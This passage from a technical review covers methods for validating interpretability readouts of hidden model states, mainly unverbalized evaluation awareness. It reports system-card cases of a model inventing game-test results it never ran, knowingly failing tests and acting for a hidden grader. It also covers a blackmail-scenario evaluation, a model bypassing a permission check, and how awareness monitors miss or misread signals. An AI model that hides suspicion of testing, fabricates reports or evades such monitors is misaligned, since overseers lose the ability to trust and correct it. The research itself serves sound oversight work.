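$$\max\{0,\; p(A) + p(B) - 1\} \;\le\; p(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min\{p(A),\, p(B)\}$$

If a readout gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.7, the value for "A and B" must lie between 0.5 and 0.7. A value of 0.9 would show that the three scores are not coherent probabilities. The inconsistency could come from either the readout or the model, since a perfect readout of an inconsistent model would also break the rule.

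Conjunctions may also be useful for training. In the comparison of 1,500 probes, those trained on statements joining two facts about cities transferred better than those trained on any other dataset, for reasons that remain unclear. Passing every logical test would still not show that a probe reads the model's own beliefs, because a simulated character's beliefs could pass the same tests.

### Repeated samples as a measure of confidence

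A verbalizer's answer comes without any indication of how reliable it is. Torrielli and colleagues used the secret-word task, with 6,000 cases for each oracle, to compare two ways of estimating reliability. One was to ask the verbalizer how confident it was. The other was to sample twenty answers to the original question and use the share of the most common one as the confidence.

They measured calibration error and AUC. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the proportion of correct answers. It is 0 if answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time, and likewise at every other level. The AUC here compares the confidence of correct and incorrect answers.

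| Target model | Calibration error, agreement | Calibration error, stated | AUC, agreement | AUC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.057 | 0.582 | 0.829 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.147 | 0.753 | 0.851 | 0.404 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.177 | 0.783 | 0.724 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.134 | 0.562 | 0.887 | 0.531 |

Agreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the oracles' stated confidence did. The Gemma-2-9B oracle gave its confidence as 100 almost every time but was right in only 22 percent of cases. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle stated higher confidence on average when it was wrong.

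It is less reliable as a probability, because it depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The figures in the table are for a temperature of 1.0. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 for Qwen3-8B hardly changed the accuracy, but the samples agreed more often and the calibration error rose from 0.057 to 0.334. Five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good temperature. A validator who wants to know whether a model suspects it is being tested has no such examples, and nobody has shown that a temperature tuned on secret words works for that question.

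If the possible answers are known in advance, scoring each one directly works better than using free text. On Qwen3-8B, this raised accuracy from 40 to 65 percent and the AUC to 0.94. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers were outside the list of candidates, including generic words such as "secret" and "password", which drew probability away from the right word.

Agreement can also be used to filter answers. On a similar secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 94.3 percent, but only 19.4 percent of the cases remained. The filter therefore kept correct answers for about 18 percent of all cases ($0.194 \times 0.943 \approx 0.18$) and discarded roughly three fifths of the correct answers that single samples would have given.

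These results depend on wrong answers being less stable than right ones. On some other tasks they are just as stable, and a validator who only looked for repeated answers would trust a wrong readout. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked an oracle what number a model was about to produce for an arithmetic problem. It answered "the number 10" whether the result was −8,369 or 138. In another test, they placed identical words in responses to complete problems and to problems with a key fact missing. In 53 of 54 pairs, the oracle gave the same verdict for both problems on whether information was missing, and it never identified the missing fact.

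### Solving for accuracy from three readouts

Under strong assumptions, we can work out how accurate each readout is from how often the readouts agree, without knowing any of the right answers. The derivation requires three yes-no readouts of the same state. Each must be equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. Their errors must also be independent given the true state, meaning that once we know the state, learning that one readout is wrong doesn't change how likely the others are to be wrong.

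Write the state as $S = +1$ or $-1$ and the answer of readout $i$ as $R_i = S E_i$, where $E_i$ is $+1$ if the readout is right and $-1$ if it is wrong. If its accuracy is $a_i$, the average of $E_i$ is $c_i = 2a_i - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect readout. Because $S^2 = 1$, the state drops out when we multiply two answers:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_i R_j] = \mathbb{E}[S^2 E_i E_j] = \mathbb{E}[E_i]\,\mathbb{E}[E_j] = c_i c_j$$

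The left side can be measured without labels. It equals $2g_{ij} - 1$, where $g_{ij}$ is the share of cases on which the two readouts agree. If yes and no are equally common, this is also the correlation between the two readouts.

Suppose readouts 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of cases, 1 and 3 on 70 percent, and 2 and 3 on 65 percent. Then

$$c_1 c_2 = 0.48, \qquad c_1 c_3 = 0.40, \qquad c_2 c_3 = 0.30$$

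Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only $c_1$:

$$c_1^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.40}{0.30} = 0.64, \qquad c_1 = 0.8$$

Therefore $c_2 = 0.48/0.8 = 0.6$ and $c_3 = 0.40/0.8 = 0.5$. Since $a_i = (1 + c_i)/2$, the accuracies are 90, 80 and 75 percent. The equations also allow $-0.8$, $-0.6$ and $-0.5$, which would mean accuracies of 10, 20 and 25 percent, so we have to assume the readouts are better than guessing.

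With two readouts, a single agreement rate can't determine both accuracies. Three readouts give three equations for three unknowns, so no equation is left to test the assumptions. A fourth readout adds three agreement rates but only one unknown. One of these rates determines its accuracy, and if the other two don't fit that accuracy, the assumptions are wrong. For example, if the fourth readout were 70 percent accurate, it would have to agree with the other three on 66, 62 and 60 percent of cases.

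### What happens when readouts share their errors

The state $S$ drops out of the calculation, so the resulting accuracies may be for a different feature. Suppose all three readouts follow a competing feature $F$, such as an opinion in the prompt, and match it on 90, 80 and 75 percent of cases. Their agreement rates will again be 74, 70 and 65 percent. The calculation then gives the readouts' accuracies for $F$, which the validator mistakenly reports as accuracies for $S$.

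Each readout's real accuracy depends on how often $F$ matches $S$. If they match in a fraction $m$ of cases and the readouts are related to $S$ only through $F$, readout $i$ has accuracy $\tfrac{1}{2}[1 + c_i(2m - 1)]$.

| How often the feature matches the state | Calculated accuracies | Real accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90, 80, 75 | 90, 80, 75 |
| 75% | 90, 80, 75 | 70, 65, 62.5 |
| 50% | 90, 80, 75 | 50, 50, 50 |

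A fourth readout that followed $F$ would also pass the test. The test can show that one common factor explains the agreement, but it cannot identify that factor.

The result can be just as misleading when only two of the readouts share their errors. Suppose three readouts are each 70 percent accurate, and the first two always give identical answers while the third errs independently. The first two agree on every case, and each agrees with the third on 58 percent. The calculation then estimates that the first two are 100 percent accurate and the third is 58 percent accurate, so the only readout that adds new evidence looks like the worst.

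Different readouts are likely to share errors when they use the same activations, because they tend to pick up whatever is prominent in the activations. In the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment, for example, PCA and k-means would have agreed without detecting the sentiment of the reviews.

A verbalizer can also share errors with the target model. Jo's oracle output "walk" for 15 of 22 responses before the model had stated a recommendation, including five of the six that ended with "drive". Jo takes this as preliminary evidence that the model leans towards walking at first. But the oracle was itself made from Qwen3-8B, so if it recovered the question from the activations, it could have reached "walk" through the same mistake as the target. Jo showed that words near the probed tokens did not explain the readings, but the comparison with unrelated texts could not rule out this shared mistake.

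### CCS and PCA as supposedly independent methods

CCS looks for logical consistency and PCA only for variation, but agreement between them may be weak evidence because both use the same contrast pairs. In *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, Emmons (2023) compared the average accuracies that Burns and colleagues had reported. CCS reached 71.2 percent, while two simpler methods, PCA and linear discriminant analysis, reached 69.2 and 69.8 percent. Emmons concluded that the contrast pairs account for most of CCS's accuracy and that the consistency loss adds little.

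The methods are also less different than they look. Let $x$ and $y$ be the positions of the two halves of a pair along some direction. Both have an average of zero after normalisation, so the quantity that PCA maximises is

$$\mathrm{Var}(x - y) = \mathbb{E}[x^2] + \mathbb{E}[y^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[xy]$$

The first two terms are large when both halves lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last is large when they lie on opposite sides of zero, which corresponds to consistency. PCA therefore favors the same two properties as CCS, so the two methods agree partly by construction.

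Farquhar and colleagues measured how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer. Two independent methods with accuracies $a$ and $b$ would be expected to agree at a rate of $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$, which is 58 percent for accuracies of 71.2 and 69.2 percent. CCS and PCA agreed more often than expected in every combination of model and dataset they tested. They took this as further evidence that the consistency requirement has little effect, and as a reason to expect that their criticisms will apply to future methods with other motivations.

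The excess agreement could also arise because accuracy is measured against an answer key, and the model's beliefs may differ from the key. If a model is wrong about 20 percent of the questions and two readouts report its beliefs perfectly, both will be 80 percent accurate and will always agree, although the formula predicts 68 percent agreement. So we can't tell from the comparison whether CCS and PCA share a defect or correctly report the same mistaken beliefs. In either case, a validator can't count them as two independent confirmations.

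The methods sometimes disagree. Schouten and Bloem found that, with activations from the full stop, PCA performed close to chance on three datasets where CCS did well.

| Dataset | CCS (median) | PCA, first component | PCA, best of five components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92% | 56% | 94% |
| Cities and countries | 98% | 51% | 97% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 92% |

PCA had found truth in each case but ranked something else above it. Without labels, a validator would have seen that the two methods agreed on only about half of the questions about cities. The validator could have rejected the claim that both methods tracked truth, but could not have determined which one did.

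### Corroboration from a more separate source

Agreement between two sources is better evidence when they have fewer ways to make the same mistake. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the two sources are partly separate. An encoder reduces the activation at each token to 16 active concepts from a learned dictionary, and a decoder, which is a language model, uses only those concepts to answer questions about the target model. A separate automatic procedure describes each concept from the texts that activate it most. When the decoder makes a surprising claim, a person can check whether the descriptions of the active concepts fit it.

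Huang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50 harmful requests, such as one for instructions to build a bomb. The model refused and usually cited the user's safety. When the researchers asked the decoder whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts referred to legal contexts and responsibility. Huang and colleagues call this independent evidence that the model represents legal concerns.

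The two sources are only partly independent, because the decoder's answer is based on the same concepts. The description, however, comes from other texts and a different procedure. This makes it less likely that the decoder invented the legal theme, but it doesn't show that legal concerns caused the refusals.

The figure of 48 out of 50 is also less specific than it seems. The concept's description includes full stops and references to future events as well as legal matters, so the concept may be active in many ordinary texts. It was also active in nearly all the cases where the decoder did not mention liability, so it can't explain why the decoder made the claim only in some cases. Counting how often the concept is active for harmless requests would show how much evidence the match provides.

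Their second example has stronger support. The same model often outputs that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked what non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30 percent of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in more than 90 percent of cases. As dates, 9/11 does come after 9/9. Huang and colleagues could also cite Meng and colleagues (2024), who found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the model's errors. That evidence came from changing the model's neurons and observing its behaviour, so it did not depend on the decoder or on the descriptions of its concepts.

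## Changing the situation so that the hidden state should change

No labels exist for whether a model suspects it is being tested, but researchers can easily name conditions that should make it more or less suspicious. An exam question with four lettered options gives a model more reason for suspicion than a request to fix a typo in a company's code. A readout of that suspicion should score higher on the exam question, and researchers can check this without knowing the correct score for either prompt.

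Before running the readout, the validator writes down which condition should raise the state and which should lower it. A control condition changes the text by about as much but should not change the state. Without this control, a readout that reacts to every edit could pass by luck, since a random movement matches the predicted direction half the time. Three predictions would all be correct by chance one time in eight. But a competing feature that changes along with the state would make all three correct every time.

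Another useful control is to leave the prompt unchanged and measure how much the results still differ. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* compared how often 35 models complied with harmful requests under different framings. Telling the models that the situation was real lowered compliance by 5.8 percentage points on average. The differences averaged only 0.14 points on 120 harmless prompts whose text was identical under every label, so noise from the testing software can't explain the effect. A validator also needs to test irrelevant edits, because identical prompts don't show how a measure responds to them.

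If the readout doesn't move, either it is a poor readout or the edit failed to change the state. The validator can look for separate evidence by asking the model afterwards whether the text came from a test. A model may recognise far more tests than it mentions. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the policy think tank IAPS, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but said so in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The model's answer may be dishonest, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the question also lets the model combine cues that it had not combined while writing its response.

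### Evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used three manipulations to test the evaluation awareness that NLAs seemed to reveal in Opus 4.6. The first compared evaluations with real use. They collected transcripts from sixteen evaluations, nine of capabilities and seven of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). They then generated NLA explanations for 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. A grader model judged whether each explanation showed awareness of a test, and a transcript counted as aware if at least one of its explanations did. A separate grader looked for awareness that the model had put into words.

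Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand, and the grader agreed with them on 97 percent. But each transcript has 50 explanations. If the grader wrongly flagged 3 percent of explanations at random, $1 - 0.97^{50}$, or 78 percent, of transcripts would contain at least one false alarm. The agreement figure is therefore of little use for judging the transcript scores, and we need to know how often the procedure flags transcripts from real use.

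The researchers had three sets of such transcripts: internal coding sessions, ordinary user conversations, and user conversations flagged for harmful content or attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The flagged conversations were the hardest control because their content resembles that of alignment evaluations. Measured awareness was low but not zero. It appeared in 2 of the 50 coding sessions (4 percent), which is less than one false alarm per thousand explanations. Both sessions were conversations about designing evaluations.

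The researchers treated this 4 percent as an approximate noise floor. Measured awareness exceeded 5 percent on ten of the sixteen evaluations, and on seven of those the model never stated any suspicion. The floor is uncertain, because 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.5 and 14 percent. A score only slightly above 5 percent is therefore weak evidence on its own.

### Steering and more realistic prompts

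Next, the researchers steered the model. They computed a vector from the difference between the activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested and those for a matched control prompt. They scaled the vector to about a tenth of the length of a typical activation, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it. This held even for the knowledge tests MMLU and GPQA Diamond, where the model never mentioned a test.

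They also re-analysed transcripts from the earlier audit. As the subtraction became stronger, measured and spoken awareness both fell steadily on three alignment evaluations. On six others, both were close to zero from the start, so there was little to suppress.

The increases are weaker evidence than the decreases. The researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the verbalizer may have just described the vector. That would show that an NLA can recognise a strong signal for testing, but not that the signal was present before they added the vector. The decreases are harder to explain this way, although removing a vector for the topic of testing might also stop the verbalizer from mentioning tests.

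For the last manipulation, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, one GPQA question originally gave measurements of an unknown compound and four lettered answers. In the new version, a user has just made something in the lab and asks which of four compounds it is. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, but several of the differences were within the noise, and where awareness started near zero, it had almost no room to fall.

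### The suspicion that the measure missed

In one alignment evaluation, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. This was the only evaluation in which spoken awareness exceeded 5 percent. Contrary to the overall pattern, measured awareness was lower than spoken awareness.

Sampling explains part of the gap. Suppose a 3,000-token response contains a 30-token passage in which the model states its suspicion. A random sample of 50 tokens has only about a 40 percent chance of including any of that passage. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the explanations for tokens right next to the stated suspicion did not express it, so a larger sample might not have helped. The model's statement is the closest thing to a label in their test.

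They conclude that the measure is relative, not calibrated. A score of 20 percent doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20 percent of the time. They also call it arbitrary to flag a transcript when any one of 50 sampled tokens shows awareness. If 1 percent of tokens show awareness, this rule flags about 40 percent of transcripts, but it would flag 87 percent with a sample of 200 tokens. Relative comparisons also need care, because a model can look more aware in evaluations with short responses than in those with long ones. In a response of only 300 tokens, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include part of a 30-token passage that shows awareness.

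### What else changed along with the suspicion

Šekrst and Geld apply their objection about artificial-looking prompts to all three manipulations. In each case, a state that encoded how artificial the prompt looked, or its benchmark format, would have moved in the same direction as a belief about being tested.

The details of the experiments support them. Rewriting the chemistry question made it more realistic, but also turned a multiple-choice item into a chat message. The steering vector came from a prompt that mentioned testing, so it probably captured the topic of testing as well as any belief about being tested. The two flagged coding sessions also suggest that the readout responds to the topic, since an engineer designing an evaluation talks about tests without testing the model.

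The grader also counted some descriptions of format as awareness. Its positive examples include "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question". It did not count an explanation that described an Indian chemistry exam, because the researchers wanted explanations that refer directly to a benchmark or test setting. A benchmark's style is good evidence of a test, but a user might paste in a benchmark question for some other reason, and a model could recognise the style without concluding that it is being tested.

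Format and belief are especially hard to separate if the model itself judges by format. The standard probe that Devbunova trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified nearly all user messages rewritten in benchmark format as tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, models classified the prompts from the same dataset themselves. The best AUC was 0.622, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.491. It did very well on real benchmark questions but mistook nearly all the rewritten user messages for tests.

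So the probe and the model made the same mistake. The probe may have been reading the format, or it may have correctly reported that the model wrongly classifies these messages as tests. Scoring the probe against the true origin of each prompt can't distinguish these explanations. The readout has to match the model's own classification, so a manipulation must change the cues that lead the model to classify a prompt as a test, and the validator must confirm that the model detected the change.

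### A crossed design

A better experiment would include conditions in which the readout's expected score depends on which of the rival states it follows. The table shows how a readout should score if it follows each of four states.

| Condition | Belief in a test | Benchmark format | Artificial content | Talk about testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmark question | High | High | High | Low |
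| Real request in benchmark format | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Novelist's request for a scene in an invented company | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Engineer's request for help with designing an evaluation | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Test disguised as ordinary work, with a cue that reveals it | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Ordinary request | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The disguised test is the most informative condition, because only a readout of the belief should score high on it, but it is also the hardest to construct. It needs a cue, because without one the model has no reason to suspect a test and the readout should score the same as for an ordinary request. But most cues, such as an implausible date or a grading script left in by mistake, make the text look artificial or bring up testing.

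An arbitrary code would avoid this. Suppose every system prompt explains that a company's testing team sends some of the requests. In half of the runs, it adds that their reference numbers are odd, and in the other half that they are even. Each request appears with an odd and an even number under both rules. Writing $r$ for the average score, with the number first and the rule second, the effect of belief is

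$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[r(\text{odd}, \text{odd}) - r(\text{even}, \text{odd}) + r(\text{even}, \text{even}) - r(\text{odd}, \text{even})\right]$$

A readout that responds only separately to the wording of the request, the number and the rule has an effect of zero, because each occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. An effect above zero means that the readout follows the combination, which indicates to the model whether this request is a test.

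A positive result would not show whether the readout also detects the vaguer suspicion a model forms when it hasn't been told a rule. A null result would count against the readout only if the model had understood the code, which a validator could check by asking separate copies of the model which requests were tests. The rule might also make the model suspicious of every request, and the scores could then be too high everywhere to show a difference. A more reliable label requires changing the model itself, for example by training it to mark the inputs it thinks are tests.

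### Using the effects of prompt edits as labels

The manipulations so far start from a prediction about the hidden state. Researchers can also edit a prompt, measure how the model's behaviour changes, and use the measured change as a label for judging interpretability tools. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) does this with an automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

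One of its cases concerns a function called randomNum, whose two parameters are named "max" and "min". The call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11, but the model Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, and in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", so the names had caused most of the errors.

To find such cases, CHIVE starts with prompts taken mostly from real conversations and samples 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-no question that defines it. An investigator agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, and another model answers the same question for 30 new responses to each version. This costs about two dollars per case.

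The researchers turn each selected edit into a claim that it changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard anything in between. The false claims are plausible because the investigator considered those edits worth testing.

The wide gap protects the labels from sampling noise. If an edit has no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time, two samples of 30 responses will almost never differ by 50 percentage points. With samples of ten, this happens about 4 percent of the time. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used the CHIVE pipeline to produce training data about Qwen3.6-27B with ten responses per prompt, so noise is a greater risk there.

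### No gain from reading the activations

Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor model the transcript and a claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. Some predictors could also make up to five queries to a tool that reads the target model's activations. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

| Available to the predictor | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
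|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also gave no gain on a second target model or with different numbers of queries. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

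The predictors made some use of the tools. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones, usually to "no effect". Its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 percent on true ones.

The explanations usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. In a subset with 479 true claims, only three had an explanation that stated the causal link. Weaker hints of this link appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, but they mostly repeated what the transcript already showed. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUC by 0.001.

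A reasonable explanation can mislead, as in one case where a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" because it had copied the default value from the description of an unrelated tool, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. The NLA explanations mentioned well-known streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of a famous name.

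Karvonen and colleagues also question how much NLAs contribute when researchers use them only to find leads. They described Opus 4.6's language-switching behaviour to two older Claude models, without giving the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. Claude Opus 4.1 included the faulty training data in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. The researchers already knew the cause when they wrote the description, which may have made the cause easier to guess. Still, the result suggests that an auditor should ask a model for hypotheses before crediting the NLA with one.

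CHIVE is only a partial test of a readout of evaluation awareness. Its cases mostly involve simple behaviours whose causes are visible in the prompt, and anyone who can sample from the model can find the answer by running the edited prompt. A readout might also detect suspicion reliably without being able to explain coding mistakes. But audits often imply that a state caused a behaviour, as well as that it was present. In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a report that a model viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check otherwise. They recommend treating causal claims based on tool outputs as suggestive at most.

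### Readouts in recent system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on safety and capability tests, with each major model. The card for Claude Mythos Preview covers measurements of unverbalized evaluation awareness and an experiment that inhibited the internal representations of that awareness. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 also had significant rates of evaluation awareness, which it did not always verbalize.

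Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) relies on individual cases. A Claude investigator with an NLA reviewed transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model, and looked for places where the internal representations differed from what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, such as knowingly failing a test or acting as if a hidden grader were present, and people reviewed them.

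In one case, the model had spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. Nobody in the conversation had mentioned grading, but the NLA explanations described the conversation as "a reward-model scoring example". This was broadly right, because the conversation was part of an automated test. But the description could also have come from the conversation's artificiality. To find out, researchers could run the same NLA on real support conversations of similar length and on fictional ones that a user requested for a novel.

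In another case, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version "wins decisively" in its runs. It had not run anything, and the NLA explanations described the results as invented. A reader of the transcript could have worked this out too, because the session had no tools for running code. Anthropic does not report a matched condition for this case, but researchers could easily create one by giving the model a way to run the games and letting it report real results in similar words. If the explanations still described those results as invented, they would be responding to the style of the report.

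## Intervening on activations to test whether the model uses what is read

A rewritten prompt changes the text along with the hidden state, so a readout can pass that test by following the text. An intervention leaves the text alone and edits the activation while the model runs. If the model uses the state that the readout reports, the edit should change what the model writes next. Joshi and colleagues express this requirement as

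$$p(y \mid do(h_c := \tilde h)) \neq p(y)$$

Here $y$ is the output, $h_c$ is the part of the activation aligned with property $c$, and $\tilde h$ is the value the researcher replaces it with. They point out that many probes can be equally accurate while using different directions, so we can't tell from accuracy which of these directions, if any, the model uses.

### Three ways to edit an activation

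Steering adds a vector. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ sets the strength relative to the length of the activation, the edit is

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,v$$

Removal, also called ablation, deletes whatever the activation contains along the direction:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Patching copies a value from another run. With $h'$ as the activation from that run, a researcher can copy all of it or only the part along $v$:

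$$h \;\rightarrow\; h' \qquad\text{or}\qquad h \;\rightarrow\; h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

For the Turin probe, $h'$ could come from "Turin is in Italy" and $h$ from "Turin is in Spain".

Steering tests whether adding the state is sufficient to produce the predicted behaviour, and removal tests whether the state is necessary for it. Patching can test either. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), copying a state from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether that state carries the information that the corrupted run lost. Copying the corrupted run's state into the clean run tests whether the clean run depends on the state being replaced.

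Patching uses values that the model produced, whereas steering can push an activation to a point that no text would reach. But copying the whole activation is a weak test of a readout. Near the end of the model, the last token's activation already contains the answer, so copying it will transfer the answer whether or not the readout is right. Copying only the component along $v$ is a more relevant test.

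The tests of evaluation awareness also used steering, but they measured its effect on the readout's score. Testing whether the model uses what is read requires measuring the effect on the model's behaviour, because an added vector may change the readout's score without changing what the model does.

### The prediction and its controls

Before the first run, the validator writes down the layer, tokens, direction and strength of the edit. They also write down which output should change and how, and an output that should stay the same. For example, steering "Turin is in Spain" towards "true" should make the model more likely to answer yes to "Is Turin in Spain?" but should not affect its answer to an arithmetic question.

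Eftekharizadeh chose the layer by how well it represented the variable and fixed that choice before looking at any intervention results. Trying every layer and reporting the one where the edit worked risks picking one that succeeded by luck. Raising the strength of the edit until the text changes carries the same risk. Eftekharizadeh also measured both the probability of the next token and the written text. The probability can show a very small effect, but if the model always picks its most likely token, the text stays the same until a different token becomes the most likely.

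The simplest control is a random vector of the same length. It rules out the possibility that any change of that size would have had the same effect, but it is a weak control. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt d$ with any given direction, which is 0.016 for activations with 4,096 numbers. Adding a random vector therefore barely changes anything the model uses. This is one reason to also use the control described earlier, a direction fitted in the same way but without access to the variable.

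Another control steers along the direction of a competing feature. If the Turin probe might track likelihood rather than truth, the validator fits a direction for likelihood and steers along it at the same strength. If both edits change the answer equally, the result isn't evidence that the probe reads truth instead of likelihood. For patching, Eftekharizadeh compares donor runs that carry different values of the variable with a neutral donor of the same length. Any foreign activation may disturb the output somewhat, so the test relies on the difference between the donors' effects.

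The output also has to remain coherent. In the test of the truth probe for Gemma-2-9B, Tiwari and colleagues found that the model still always answered "True" or "False". An edit that made the model answer "False" to everything would also pass this check, so they also measured how much of the activation each edit removed and how far it moved the next-token probabilities. Accuracy on unrelated questions would be another useful check.

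### Replacing a rabbit with a mouse

An NLA's reconstructor can turn any text into an activation, which provides an unusual way to make a steering vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to test two explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations.

They began with a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The test had four steps:

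1. Edit the explanation $z$ at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". Call the result $z^*$.
2. Run both texts through the reconstructor and subtract: $\Delta = \hat h(z^*) - \hat h(z)$.
3. Add this vector to the real activation, at the line break only: $h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\Delta/\|\Delta\|$.
4. Let the model write the second line.

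When $\alpha$ was 0.5 or more, making the added vector at least half as long as the activation, no line ended in "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, and each appeared about equally often. Together they ended fewer than 80 percent of the lines, because some of the text partly broke down, as in "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers describe the steering as successful only about half the time.

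A random vector might also have stopped the model from writing "rabbit", but it would be very unlikely to produce "mouse", so this vector had a specific effect. However, the edited explanation contained the word "mouse" many times, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the vector may simply have made that word more likely. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model had a plan and that the edit changed it.

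Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, scaled to the right length, had no effect on Opus 4.6. One possible reason is that a reconstruction leaves out part of the activation. Subtracting one reconstruction from another cancels the errors they share, but replacing the activation puts those errors into the model. Another is that the plan matters most at a different layer. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA was trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

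### Replacing a reward with a penalty

In the second case, the user asked for a random odd integer between 0 and 100, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the code, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's explanations described even numbers as rewarded.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations at one token, the bracket that closes the line of code. They averaged the resulting vectors over five explanations, added the average at that token, sampled one answer, and repeated the procedure ten times. Odd answers were more common than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

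This is the stronger of the two tests because the edit does not specify the behaviour it should produce. A vector that only promoted the word "penalty" would not obviously make the model output 37 instead of 42. For the edit to work, later computation has to use the information about the penalty to choose the number.

Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker interpretation, in which the vector may carry the content of the edit, so that the model responds as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. On this reading, the experiment shows a causal link between the state and the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a certain output, since each would respond to the steering in the same way.

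Further experiments could test whether the vector only reverses an existing representation of the reward or adds a new message about a penalty. A researcher could add the same vector while asking for an even number under a neutral system prompt that ends in the same bracket. If the vector only reverses a representation, it should do little, because there is no reward to reverse. If it adds a message about a penalty, it should push the model towards odd numbers. A better control than a random vector would come from an edit such as "long answers are penalized", which introduces a penalty unrelated to even numbers.

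Both cases also test the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. Anyone could write "even numbers are penalized" without reading an explanation, then convert it into a vector. A validator could compare the verbalizer's edited explanations with handwritten ones to check whether the verbalizer's reading contributed anything. If both steer equally well, the result confirms that the reconstructor can turn text into vectors that steer the model, but adds little support for the verbalizer's reading.

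The effect is also fragile. Changing the size of the reward in the code greatly changed how often the model gave even numbers to begin with, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through the model's public interface. The estimates are also imprecise. With ten answers per strength, 5 odd answers are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19 to 81 percent.

### Directions that separate and directions that move

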